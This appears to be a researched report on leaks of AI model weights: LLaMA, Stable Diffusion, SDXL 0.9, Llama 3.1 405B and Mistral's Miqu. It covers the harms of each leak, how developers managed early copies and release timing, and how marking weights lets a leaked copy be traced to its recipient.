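On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) accepted that researchers benefit from open models and that a few large companies might otherwise dominate AI, but complained that Meta had apparently done no serious risk assessment, although in their view it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated".

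This judgement could be criticised as hindsight, since the senators made it after the leak. Their questions to Meta were more useful. They asked what Meta had done before the release to estimate the chance that LLaMA would reach unauthorised people, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, which technical safeguards it had used to stop the model from spreading, and whether it had tracked the copies afterwards. A developer planning a gated release could ask the same questions, because each concerns something it can find out or decide in advance.

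The senators also asked about alternatives. Meta could have let researchers use LLaMA through an API or inside its own restricted computing environment. Either way, no one outside Meta would have had the files to leak. But researchers who use a model only through an API can't examine or change its weights, and letting them do that was much of the point of the release. A restricted environment could have allowed more, but Meta would have had to pay for the computers and supervise what people took out.

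The senators asked for answers by 15 June. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment and that Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. Some experts told the site that the letter was a threat to open-source AI because it came while Congress was considering how to regulate the field.

### What people built with LLaMA

LLaMA continued whatever text it received. Unlike a chatbot, it had no extra training to answer questions or refuse some of them. The first people to try it were often disappointed. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and he published better ones within days.

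Hardware looked like a more serious obstacle. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint, since most people couldn't run the largest version. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, soon weakened that constraint. On 5 March Presser's page included a quote from a user who was running the 65-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight on one rented processor, for $1.50 an hour. Meta's code had needed eight processors. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that ran the models on ordinary computers, and the programmer Simon Willison used it to run the two smallest on a laptop. Developers who rely on a model's size to keep the public from using it may be protected for only a few days.

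Researchers at Stanford trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The same article describes BasedGPT, a LLaMA chatbot on the messaging service Discord, which users prompted into producing hate speech. Its creator, Alfredo Ortega, said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately.

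Ortega's case makes it harder to blame the leak for what people did with LLaMA. If his claim is true, BasedGPT would have existed without the torrent. The Stanford group also acted as an authorised user might, consulting Meta about Alpaca's weights instead of publishing them straight away. These projects show what could happen once Meta had sent the weights to outsiders, but not what the leak added.

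### From approved researchers to almost everyone

On 18 July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use. Applicants no longer had to show that they were researchers, but some restrictions remained. Axios mentions a policy against uses such as fraud and harassment, and Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reports that companies with at least 700 million monthly users had to request a separate licence. Meta counted more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, compared with 100,000 for LLaMA in almost five months (*Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2*, 2023).

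Meta kept the form and the emailed link. *Getting the models*, a page of its later documentation, still describes both, along with the option of downloading from Hugging Face or another site. The procedure now serves mainly to get people to accept a licence. When a model is open to nearly everyone, a forwarded link only lets someone use Meta's bandwidth without accepting the licence.

The evidence that the leak pushed Meta into opening its models is weak. Meta cited demand from researchers and its long record of sharing AI work. According to the senators, its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success. The leak may have contributed by showing how much outsiders would build on LLaMA, and it had certainly made secrecy pointless for that model. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much either of these affected its decision.

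Before releasing Llama 2 to the public, Meta had its own staff and outside testers try to provoke the model into harmful answers, and it used the results to adjust the model. The original LLaMA had reached the public as a research model, with some measurements of its bias and toxicity but no training to refuse requests.

### Whether the leak did harm

In March 2023 opinions of the leak differed sharply. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried less about LLaMA itself than about the wider trend. He argued that each widely distributed model with unknown abilities was another gamble, and that companies were racing to distribute models ever more widely. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation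 in Washington, thought Meta had ended up with the worst combination, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious user.

On the other side, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had long predicted malicious use of language models, yet there seemed to be no documented cases. Presser expected the benefits to be at least ten times as great as the harm. He thought few people had the skill, patience and ill will to misuse such a model, though he could imagine one being used to defraud elderly people by telephone. Di Ferrante valued open models as protection against a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others. The Batch agreed with Meserole that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence, but saw this as a reason to let everyone have the model.

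Three months later, the senators had a strong motive to collect examples of harm but found few. Someone had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The public demonstration of Stanford's Alpaca had given false and troubling answers, but Alpaca was a research project and its own team took the demonstration down. The senators also noted that LLaMA would write a begging letter from a supposed son in trouble, which ChatGPT refused to do. This showed that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but not that any fraudster had used it.

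The short list is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because most of the damage Ladish feared would not have shown up in the kind of evidence people collected. The developer has no record of how a model is used on a private computer, and the recipient of a scam email can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. To study NovelAI's leak, Zhang and colleagues could at least measure prices on a marketplace for drawings, but no comparable study of the LLaMA leak appears to exist.

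After 18 July 2023, almost anyone could get a newer Meta model for free, so a person who wanted one for spam had little need for the leaked copy. Most of the harm that would not have happened without the leak must therefore have occurred in the four and a half months before that date, or come from people who preferred a model without refusals. The benefits of the leak were smaller for the same reason, since hobbyists would have got an open Llama by the summer anyway, unless the leak persuaded Meta to release it. This reasoning applies only to models whose developer soon decides to publish. If Meta had kept LLaMA's successors private, the leaked weights would have given outsiders an advantage for much longer.

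Biderman had a different concern. She told The Verge that if people didn't respect a company's good-faith attempts to share its technology, relations between companies and researchers would become more hostile and companies would find it harder to release things. Meta, however, went on to give Llama 2 to a much larger group of people and asked them fewer questions.

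## Models leaked shortly before their planned release

Stability AI had promised to publish its image models and was letting selected people try them first. Two of these models leaked before their planned release, Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and SDXL 0.9 in the summer of 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B apparently leaked early too, in July 2024, though the evidence is thinner. These cases differ from the earlier LLaMA leak because Meta had announced no plan to give that model to the general public.

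### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages: beta testers first used a version on the company's servers, then researchers could get the weights, and finally anyone could download them. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* opened the researcher stage, with Hugging Face to host the weights for people with approved access and a public release to follow "soon". On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had received the "code" the week before. ETCentric presumably meant the weights, since the announcement already linked to the code.

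More than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day with Stable Diffusion, but they appear to have had access only to the hosted version. Some companies had early copies of the model, including NovelAI, which later built its own image model on it.

Stable Diffusion was "reportedly leaked on 4chan prior to its release date", according to *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The entry says 4chan users then made pornographic deepfakes, or realistic fake images, of celebrities. It cites a single news report and doesn't estimate how many images people made. ActuIA, a trade publication, gives a similar account, which may rest on the same report.

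The database dates the incident to 17 August. PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) shows that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, announced the public release on 22 August, about five days later. The gap could have been longer if 17 August is the date of the deepfakes and the files were already circulating by then.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts the leak 12 days after the first hosted release. If the leak was on 17 August, the hosted release was on 5 August, which is plausible because the hosted test was already large when the researcher stage began the following week. If Solaiman counted from the researcher stage instead, the leak would fall at around the time of the public release. Five days is therefore the best available estimate of the gap between the leak and the public release, but the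 evidence for it is weak.

The leaker's identity is not public, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* doesn't mention a leak. The company recommended version 1.4 to the public and described it as only "a few extra training steps" beyond version 1.3, which researchers had received. The leaked files were probably version 1.3, so 4chan users had nearly the same model that the public received a few days later.

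The public version came with a licence and a safety classifier, a program that checks the generated images and removes unwanted ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) points out that people who downloaded the model could easily switch the classifier off. It also suggests that Stability AI had not used the beta test to look for ways of making sexual images of people without their consent. The deepfakes on 4chan harmed the people in them, but the public release let far more people make such images. In September, a technique called DreamBooth let users adapt the model to a particular person with three to five photographs. This extended the danger from celebrities to anyone with pictures online, and the five days of early access contributed very little to it.

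### SDXL 0.9, summer 2023

SDXL was a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. Stability AI offered version 0.9 for research only, to collect feedback before openly releasing version 1.0, which it planned to do in mid-July 2023. Researchers had to apply through Hugging Face with an academic email address.

The best record of what followed is a log kept by Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models. Civitai wrote there that an undisclosed number of testers and "community creators" had early access, and that the model had leaked to torrent sites. It doesn't date the leak, but the leak had evidently happened by 9 July, when a new entry replaced this information. Civitai had also uploaded a copy to its own site, but would not open it to users until it had authorisation.

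According to the log, Stability AI had opened version 0.9 to everybody by 9 July, with some restrictions. Civitai had seen no official announcement. By 11 July the application form was back, but Stability AI was accepting all applications. Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, at least 17 days after the leak.

The timing suggests that the company gave up on restricting a model that was already in a torrent. However, an employee could have opened the downloads by mistake, which would also explain why the form came back so soon. Either way, anyone could now get version 0.9 legitimately by filling in the form, which still required them to accept the research licence.

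### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

A newsletter, an online article and an investment site all describe Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights as leaked before its release on 23 July 2024, but none of them is a strong source. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper dated the same day, describes the model as comparable to GPT-4 on many tasks.

NewBeeNLP reports in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* that a user announced the leak early on 23 July. That is probably Chinese time, in which case it was still 22 July in California and the leak came about a day before the release.

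The accounts disagree about where the files came from. The GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* describes almost 820 gigabytes "accidentally" exposed in a Hugging Face repository. The investment site LongPort traces the leak to a GitHub repository belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but also mentions leaked evaluation data (the model's test scores) in the same passage.

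There may have been two leaks, one of scores through GitHub and one of weights through Hugging Face. GitHub's limit on file sizes allows a table of scores but not the weights of such a large model. The size also supports the Hugging Face account. A set of 820 gigabytes would be the full model without quantisation, since 405 billion weights at two bytes each come to 810 gigabytes.

If the newsletter is right, the leak could have happened without any early recipient breaking a promise. Companies often upload a large model to a private repository before launch and make it public at the announced hour. Somebody may have changed the setting too soon or forgotten to set the repository to private. Meta does not appear to have commented on the leak, and it went ahead with the release. There is no public information about who else held early copies. These accounts support only cautious claims about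 the leak's timing, and they are too weak to judge how Meta controlled its copies.

### What a leak costs when the release is days away

A leak shortly before a planned release gives people a model they would soon have had anyway. The leak of Llama 3.1 405B may have given them little practical head start. At 11 megabytes per second, the speed Shawn Presser got from the LLaMA torrent, the 820 gigabytes would have taken about 21 hours to download, so many people would have received the last files at about the time Meta published them.

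A leak also takes away the developer's chance to postpone or cancel the release if a final test reveals a serious fault. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends opening access gradually so that developers and defenders can watch how people use a model before the next step. After a leak, the remaining steps no longer restrict anyone willing to use the leaked copy.

A made-up example shows how these two losses compare. Suppose each day of early availability costs a developer $10,000. Suppose also that the last tests have a 1% chance of persuading it to keep the model private, in which case a leak would cost $10 million. Five days before the release, the expected cost of a leak is $50,000 for the lost days plus $100,000 for the lost chance to cancel. One day before, the first amount is only $10,000, but the second is still $100,000 if the last test results have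 not arrived. The expected cost of a leak therefore depends on both the release date and when the developer makes its final decision.

Even a successful correction may not reach everyone. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models can't make users adopt updates. The same applies to people who already have a leaked early version. The leaked and released versions of Stable Diffusion differed only slightly, but another developer might use the last week before release to remove a dangerous ability.

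These leaks did little harm, but that is little evidence of how good the access controls were. Stability AI meant to restrict the weights to approved people for a certain period, but failed twice in a year. Solaiman explains that this is hard because researchers share things within their own circles, and the developer can't fully monitor whether they lend out their login details or send someone the files. She still thinks restricting downloads is worthwhile because it creates some obstacles. Her paper appeared in February 2023, the same month Meta began sending LLaMA to researchers under a similar arrangement.

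A model meant to stay private may not leak as often, though. A company about to publish its weights has little reason to pay for strict controls, and a recipient who expects the files to be public next week may see no harm in sharing them now. Both would probably be more careful with a model the developer never intended to publish. These leaks are therefore better evidence about loosely guarded early copies than about gated releases in general.

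### The number of early copies

A developer can count the copies it has approved before any of them leaks. If each of *n* holders independently has the same small chance *q* of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 0.1%, that chance is about 1% for ten holders, 10% for a hundred, and 63% for a thousand. On these assumptions, cutting a thousand recipients to a hundred would prevent most leaks.

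But nobody has measured *q*, and it must differ between a university laboratory and an enthusiast who makes images for an online audience. Stable Diffusion is also the only one of the three leaks with a published number of early holders, so these cases give no basis for choosing a limit.

Deciding what to count is also difficult. Stability AI could have counted everyone using Stable Diffusion, but most of those more than 11,000 people had no files to leak. Counting only approved applications could give too low a figure. Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* let a person accept the terms on behalf of an employer, so one approval might put the weights on a server that a whole department could read. The most useful figure would be the number of people and machines able to read the weights, including those at partner companies and hosting sites. A developer can ask recipients for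 this information but can't easily check their answers.

If Llama 3.1 405B leaked from a repository with the wrong setting, the number of copies of its weights would have been little help as a warning sign, because one copy is enough for that type of leak.

### The days left until release

The time left before release is even easier to record if the developer writes down the planned date at the time. Dates given in later accounts can be misleading, because plans change and a leak may bring a release forward.

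| Model | Leak known by | Release expected at the time | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 17 August 2022 | Within weeks | 22 August, 5 days later |
| SDXL 0.9 | 9 July 2023 at the latest | 18 July, 9 days later | 26 July (version 1.0), 17 days later |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 July 2024 (US time) | The next day | 23 July, 1 day later |

On 18 August 2022, ETCentric still expected Stable Diffusion in "the coming weeks", but Stability AI released it four days later. The company may have hurried because of the leak, or it may have planned that date all along. SDXL came out eight days after its expected date.

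A leak probably becomes more likely as the release approaches. More people need the files, because hosting companies have to install the model and partners have to test their products with it. Publicity attracts people who want to be the first to have the model, and a leaker can satisfy them only before the official release. People who have the files may also feel safer leaking them, since the developer loses less from a leak at that point and is unlikely to sue over a file it is about to give away.

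However, this argument is about daily risk, and fewer days remain for a leak as the release approaches. If the chance of a leak were 0.2% a day for 27 days and 1% a day for the last three, the last three days would carry a total risk of about 3%, compared with about 5% for the first 27. A developer that relaxed until the final days would then ignore most of the risk. Three leaks with uncertain dates are far too few to estimate the real rates.

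More basically, the countdown can't identify which releases will leak, because it precedes every planned release, including those that go smoothly. It can still help a developer decide when to have staff on duty and when to send out copies. For example, a partner that needs two days to install a model doesn't need the weights three weeks in advance.

The developer could also send hosting companies encrypted files and supply the key at release. Solaiman lists encryption of weights among the available protections, and it suits a host that only needs to have the files in place. Researchers and testers need the key straight away because they have to run the model.

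The developer could guard against mistakenly making a repository public by running a program that tries to open it every few minutes without logging in. If the attempt succeeds before the launch, the program closes the repository and alerts someone. Even at the 220 megabytes per second that Presser got from Meta's server, the full set of Llama 3.1 405B files would take just over an hour to download, so a check every ten minutes could have interrupted the first copy. Stable Diffusion, at a few gigabytes, would take less than a minute to download at that speed.

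## Mistral's Miqu, 2024: a copy held by a customer

In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers put a copy of one of the company's models online. Mistral had not announced a release date for the model, but had given copies to a few customers so that it could start working with them. Within about three days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained where the leaked copy had come from, whereas Meta had refused to say whether the leaked LLaMA files were genuine.

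### An anonymous upload and three days of guessing

On or about 28 January, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous user, who VentureBeat thought might have been Miqu Dev, posted a link to it on 4chan.

Miqu Dev didn't name the model's developer. *Create README.md*, the first version of the model's page, describes it only as the "first model in the potential series" and gives its prompt format as "Mistral". A prompt format is the set of markers that shows a chat model where each message starts and ends. This format suggested that Mistral had developed the model, but anyone can train a model to use the same markers.

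People who tried the model argued about its origin in a discussion on Hugging Face. Some suspected a leak of Mistral Medium, the best model Mistral was selling at the time, which customers could use only as a hosted service. Others thought somebody had combined existing models or trained one on Mistral Medium's answers, a technique called distillation. A distilled model is hard to tell from a leaked one by the style of its answers alone. A scientist at the bank JP Morgan wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Some suspected Mistral of leaking the model deliberately, since it had released Mixtral through a torrent the month before.

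The model attracted attention because it performed well. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early tests mostly put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Second State, a software company, reproduced another tester's results, which placed it just behind Mistral Medium on a conversation test. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, but they suggest the model was close to the best one Mistral sold.

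### What Mensch disclosed

Mensch confirmed the leak on X on 31 January, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, Meta's open model, as soon as it had its full set of computers, to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". The main stage of training finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released its first open model, Mistral 7B, so the leaked model was about four months old.

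Mensch did not say that the files were Mistral Medium, although many readers took his post as confirmation. The files may have been an early prototype of it, which would explain the similar answers and slightly lower scores.

He also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which is hard to reconcile with giving it to only a few selected customers. He may have meant that Mistral was open about the model with potential customers. The number of customers with copies, the customer's name, the employee's name and the terms of the contract are not public.

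It is also unknown whether the watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognise its own model, identified the leaker. A watermark shared by all customers could show only that the files were Mistral's, while one unique to each customer (a recipient mark) could have led Mistral to the company whose copy leaked. Mensch's quick answer fits a recipient mark, but the customer may have admitted the leak, or may have been the only one with this version.

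Mensch's post is the only evidence of how the files leaked. He had a motive to play down the leak, and the words "old" and "over-enthusiastic" both help make it sound minor. But nothing public contradicts him, and Mistral had been planning to give customers this kind of access.

### Why customers had the files

In a 2023 memo to investors, *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*, Mistral's founders promised that customers would always have access to the trained weights. They also intended to give integrators, companies that install software for other businesses, full access to Mistral's best unpublished model. They argued that businesses were reluctant to send sensitive data to a model they could neither inspect nor run themselves. Reporting on the memo by Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, supports the authenticity of the copy online.

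On 27 September 2023, the day the training finished, Mistral announced in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) that it would offer private models for customers' own premises or private clouds, and would provide both the weights and the source code. It was still working on a hosted service, which opened in December, so a customer that wanted to try the new model that autumn probably had to receive the files.

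Customers and researchers both keep their copies on machines that the developer doesn't run, but the developer knows less about who can reach a customer's copy. Meta could decide on each LLaMA applicant individually, whereas Mistral chose a company, which then decided who could open the files. Those people might include contractors, or employees who joined months after the company signed the contract, and Mistral had no chance to vet any of them.

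Counting contracts can therefore understate the risk of a leak, as counting approved applications could for SDXL 0.9. Suppose five customers each let 40 people read the files, and each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them. Counting only five holders would give a risk of about 0.5%, but counting all 200 people gives about 18%. The 0.1% is invented, as before, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend much on the exact figure as long as it is small.

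Monitoring is also harder, because a customer that runs a model on its own machines to keep its data private won't want the developer watching those machines. The developer could ask for less, such as a list of the accounts that have opened the weight files, which would reveal nothing about the customer's data. But the customer would produce that list, and the developer would largely have to trust it.

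A customer may be safer than an individual researcher in one respect, because a company has a contract, money and a reputation to lose if the files leak. Its employees don't necessarily share those reasons to guard them. If Mensch's description is right, the leaker was excited about the model and wanted others to have it, and may not have considered that their employer could be sued.

### How quantisation helped the model spread

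Mensch's wording suggests that Mistral itself had supplied the model in quantised form. This would have suited customers, who had to provide their own hardware. Miqu Dev uploaded three versions, and a user in the discussion *Might consider attribution* suggested that the leaker had made the smaller ones from the largest.

Featherless AI's *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a hosting company's page for a converted copy, lists the model as having 69 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they would take up 138 gigabytes. The version history of *miqu-1-70b* shows that the leaked files were much smaller. The download times below again assume the LLaMA torrent's speed of 11 megabytes per second.

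| Version | Size (gigabytes) | Average bits per weight | Download time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original (not leaked) | 138 | 16 | About 3.5 hours |
| Largest leaked file | 48.8 | 5.7 | 74 minutes |
| Middle leaked file | 41.4 | 4.8 | 63 minutes |
| Smallest leaked file | 25.5 | 3.0 | 39 minutes |

The three leaked files add up to 116 gigabytes, so the leaker saved little time by uploading them instead of a 16-bit version. Downloaders benefited more, because each needed only one file. The smallest file fits on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, while the 16-bit version would need several expensive graphics processors. One user reported running the model on a rented server without a graphics card for $30 a month and getting answers to requests of under 2,000 tokens in less than a minute.

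The format also helped, because the files were ready for llama.cpp, the program that had let people run LLaMA on ordinary computers. A single file in this format holds the weights, the vocabulary and a description of the architecture, so a person who had the program could download one file and start chatting.

Quantisation also protected Mistral a little, because the most accurate version of the model apparently stayed private. By 30 January a user called 152334H had converted the largest file back to 16 bits, but this couldn't restore the precision lost to rounding. If quantisation had rounded 0.1234 to 0.12, for example, the converted file would contain 0.1200. The conversion still helped people who wanted to modify the model, since common fine-tuning tools expect 16-bit files. Users kept asking Mensch for the original weights.

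### Attribution instead of a takedown

Anlatan and Meta had both sent takedown notices, but Mensch proposed an edit titled "Might consider attribution" to the model's page on Hugging Face. Miqu Dev's page then included the edit and, under the heading *miqu 70b*, showed "Leaked from" above a large logo drawn in text characters.

Most commenters were delighted, and many wrote that the leak had been good publicity for Mistral. One objected angrily that the model was stolen and pointed out that it was an early-access version, which might have had serious faults that only Mistral knew about.

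A removal request would probably have achieved little by then. When another user asked in *Ethical issue(s)* for the model to be taken down, people replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. A takedown might also have annoyed the independent programmers Mistral had been trying to win over with its open models. Mistral tolerated the copy, but the model's legal position was unclear because Mensch asked for credit without granting a licence.

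The files were still on Miqu Dev's page in April 2025, more than a year later. In 2026, Featherless AI still offered the converted copy, and Hugging Face still had wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a larger model a user had built from the leaked weights.

### What the leak cost Mistral

Mistral has published no estimate of its losses. The most direct loss would have been revenue from customers who ran Miqu for free instead of paying for Mistral Medium. Hobbyists may have done this, but Mistral most wanted large companies as customers, and a bank, for example, is unlikely to build a product on leaked weights that come without a licence or support.

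The model also soon lost its lead when Mistral launched a stronger one, Mistral Large, on 26 February, four weeks after the leak. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch later told the investor Elad Gil that about 1,000 customers came almost at once when Mistral Large became available on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. By March 2025 Mistral's customers included Axa, Mars and Cisco, according to Fortune (2025). A funding round in September 2025 valued the company at €11.7 billion, according to Sacra, an investment research firm.

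This growth makes a crippling loss very unlikely, but money was pouring into AI companies in those years, and Mistral might have grown faster without the leak. The publicity may also have brought in more business than the leaked copy took away.

The leak could have done more harm if Miqu had been trained on a customer's confidential documents. The weights might have retained parts of them, and the leak would then have harmed the customer as well as Mistral. Mistral's founders had also offered in their memo to specialise models for individual clients, but there is no sign that they did so with Miqu, which Mistral apparently gave to several customers.

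In 2026 Mistral AI's *Services* still offered deployment in a customer's own environment as an alternative to hosting. But the company's technical documentation, *Deployment*, lists customers' own hardware only for open-weight models, and lists cloud providers and Mistral's own computers for commercial ones. When a cloud provider runs the model, the customer doesn't need the files, although the provider may hold a copy outside Mistral. Mistral also had less to keep secret by then, because in December 2025 it had openly released Mistral Large 3, which *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes as the company's most capable model to date.

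### What Mistral could have counted

Mistral knew which customers it had sent the files to, and it could have kept a list from the first delivery with the version and date of each copy. Giving no customer a copy would have ruled out the business the founders had described to investors. But once its hosted service opened in December, Mistral could have required each customer either to use the service or to give a reason for needing the files, such as having data the customer was not allowed to send outside the company. Nobody outside Mistral knows how many of the early customers had such a reason.

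The number of people at each customer who can read the files is closer to the cause of the leak. A company can let a thousand employees query a model through an internal website while only two or three administrators have access to its files. Before the leak, a limit of five people with access would therefore have seemed reasonable, provided that the contract required customers to report the number. However, the leaker may have been one of the administrators, so the customer could have been within the limit when the files leaked.

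Mistral could also have recorded how long each customer kept a copy after a newer model had replaced it. If customers had been required to delete the old model within 30 days of the December launch, the deadline would have passed in January, probably before the upload. But customers that had to run the model themselves could not have switched to a hosted service. The employee could also have copied the files in October, when the model was new, and deleting the official copy would not have removed the private one. Mistral had no way to check remotely that every copy was gone.

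Miqu was an old model, but it performed almost as well as the one Mistral was charging for. Customers and developers may both be tempted to guard old models less carefully, which would have been a mistake in this case.

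## Marking copies so that a leak can be traced

If a developer sends identical files to a thousand people and one of them posts the files online, the files alone can't show who did it. To make a leak traceable, the developer can give each recipient a personal download link, hide a different mark in the weights of each copy, or train each copy to give its own set answer to secret prompts. These methods can point to the recipient whose copy got out, but they can't prove that this recipient leaked it, because a colleague could have shared the files or an intruder could have stolen them.

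### What a download link can show

Giving each recipient a personal download link takes almost no effort, since the developer only has to keep a list of who received which link. The developer can then identify the source if the leaker publishes the link along with the files, as the LLaMA leaker seems to have done by accident.

However, the link is not part of the model, so a leaker can remove the evidence by deleting one small script from the folder, without affecting how well the weights work. The developer can then only check its download logs and rule out people who never used their links. If 600 of 1,000 recipients had downloaded the model before it leaked, 600 suspects would remain.

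### How a mark in the weights works

A mark in the weights is harder for a leaker to leave out, because no one can run the model without them. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) developed an early method whose basic idea is still in use. They mainly wanted to let owners prove that a model was theirs, but they suggested that owners could also put a different mark in each copy they distribute.

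The developer first chooses a secret key, a table of random multipliers with one row for each bit of the mark. To read a bit, the developer multiplies each weight in a chosen part of the model by the matching number in that bit's row and adds up the results, an operation called a projection. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. In symbols, bit *j* is 1 when Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ 0, where *w*ᵢ are the weights and *X*ⱼᵢ are the multipliers in row *j*.

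Suppose four weights are 0.30, −0.10, 0.25 and 0.05, and the multipliers are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The total is −0.10, so the bit is 0. If the recipient's string needs a 1 in this position, the developer can add 0.05 to the first two weights and subtract 0.05 from the other two. The total becomes +0.10 and the bit becomes 1. A real mark spreads each bit over far more weights, so each weight has to change much less. Someone without the key sees only ordinary-looking numbers and doesn't know which sums to calculate.

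Uchida and colleagues found that editing a finished model in this way made it less accurate. When they changed the weights of a trained image classifier until all 256 bits of a mark were correct, its error rate rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. Adding a penalty for wrong bits during training worked better, because it produced weights that both classified images well and contained the mark. The error rate was then 7.97%, about the same as without a mark.

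When a leaked file turns up, the developer calculates the same sums from its weights and looks for the resulting string in its list of recipients. In the 2017 tests, all 256 bits were still correct after fine-tuning, and after pruning (a form of compression) that set 65% of the weights in the marked layer to zero. When pruning set 80% to zero, two bits were wrong. Writing a second mark over the first corrupted 31% of the bits in the smallest layer tested, but only 0.4% in the largest. The tests used small image classifiers and did not try to tell a large number of recipients apart.

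### How many bits a developer needs

Giving 5,000 recipients different strings takes at least 13 bits, which allow 2^13, or 8,192, possible strings, while 12 bits allow only 4,096. But with 5,000 of the 8,192 strings assigned, an unrelated model, which would produce an arbitrary string, would match one of the recipients 61% of the time.

A longer string leaves most of the possibilities unused. With 64 random bits there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible strings, so the chance that an unrelated file exactly matches any of the 5,000 is about 3 in 10^16.

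If a leaked copy has been altered, some of the bits in its identifying string will be wrong, so the developer has to accept near matches. Each extra error it allows greatly increases the number of strings that count as a match. For each recipient, one string matches exactly, 64 differ from it in one bit, and 2,016 differ in two. If the developer allows up to six wrong bits, about 83 million strings count as a match for each recipient.

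| Wrong bits allowed, out of 64 | Chance that an unrelated file matches one of 5,000 recipients |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3 in 10^16 |
| 6 | About 2 in 100 million |
| 16 | About 18% |

These figures assume that each bit read from an unrelated file is as random as a coin toss. Under the same assumption, a 512-bit mark keeps the chance of a false match below 1 in 10^24 even if the developer allows a quarter of the bits to be wrong.

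In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured false matches with 32-bit marks, accepting a match if at least 75% of the bits were correct. They tried wrong keys 200 times and got one false match, a rate of 0.5%. An older method, ELLMark, gave 176 false matches in the same test, or 88%. One false match is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but guessing each bit at random would give a similar figure, 0.35%. Even 0.5% is too high for a large gated release, because checking a leaked file against 5,000 recipients would produce about 25 false matches.

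### Marks that survive quantisation and fine-tuning

People who get hold of a leaked language model soon quantise and fine-tune it, so a useful mark has to survive both. Zhang, Xu and Zhu tested their mark on language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. They edited the finished weights directly, but this did much less harm than the edits in the 2017 experiment. In the smallest model, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell only from 47.51% to 47.50%. Their method spreads each bit over many weights and repeats the mark in different parts of the model, so each bit is in effect decided by a vote across the copies.

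All 32 bits of the mark were still correct when the weights were stored at 8 bits each, and at least 29 were correct at 4 bits per weight. The mark also survived ordinary fine-tuning without errors. When the researchers made the training steps a thousand times larger, 7 of the 32 bits were wrong. Adding further marks did not damage the earlier ones, as it had with the 2017 method.

Making a separate copy for each recipient can be slow if every copy needs its own training. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to avoid this by preparing the marks in advance. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. A standard mark has 16 positions with four possible values each. The researchers train a small set of weight changes for each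 value at each position, 64 sets in all, and can combine them in about 4.3 billion ways. Training took about two hours for a model with 16 billion weights, and a desktop computer could then assemble a recipient's copy in 3.2 seconds.

To read the mark, the developer subtracts its unmarked original from the leaked weights and calculates which of the 64 sets the difference contains. This method identified every copy in tests with up to 10,000 recipients, and still recovered every mark after quantisation to 3 bits per weight. A second method, which observes which experts the model uses, recovered at least 98% of the positions after fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning was light, with 300 training steps of two examples each.

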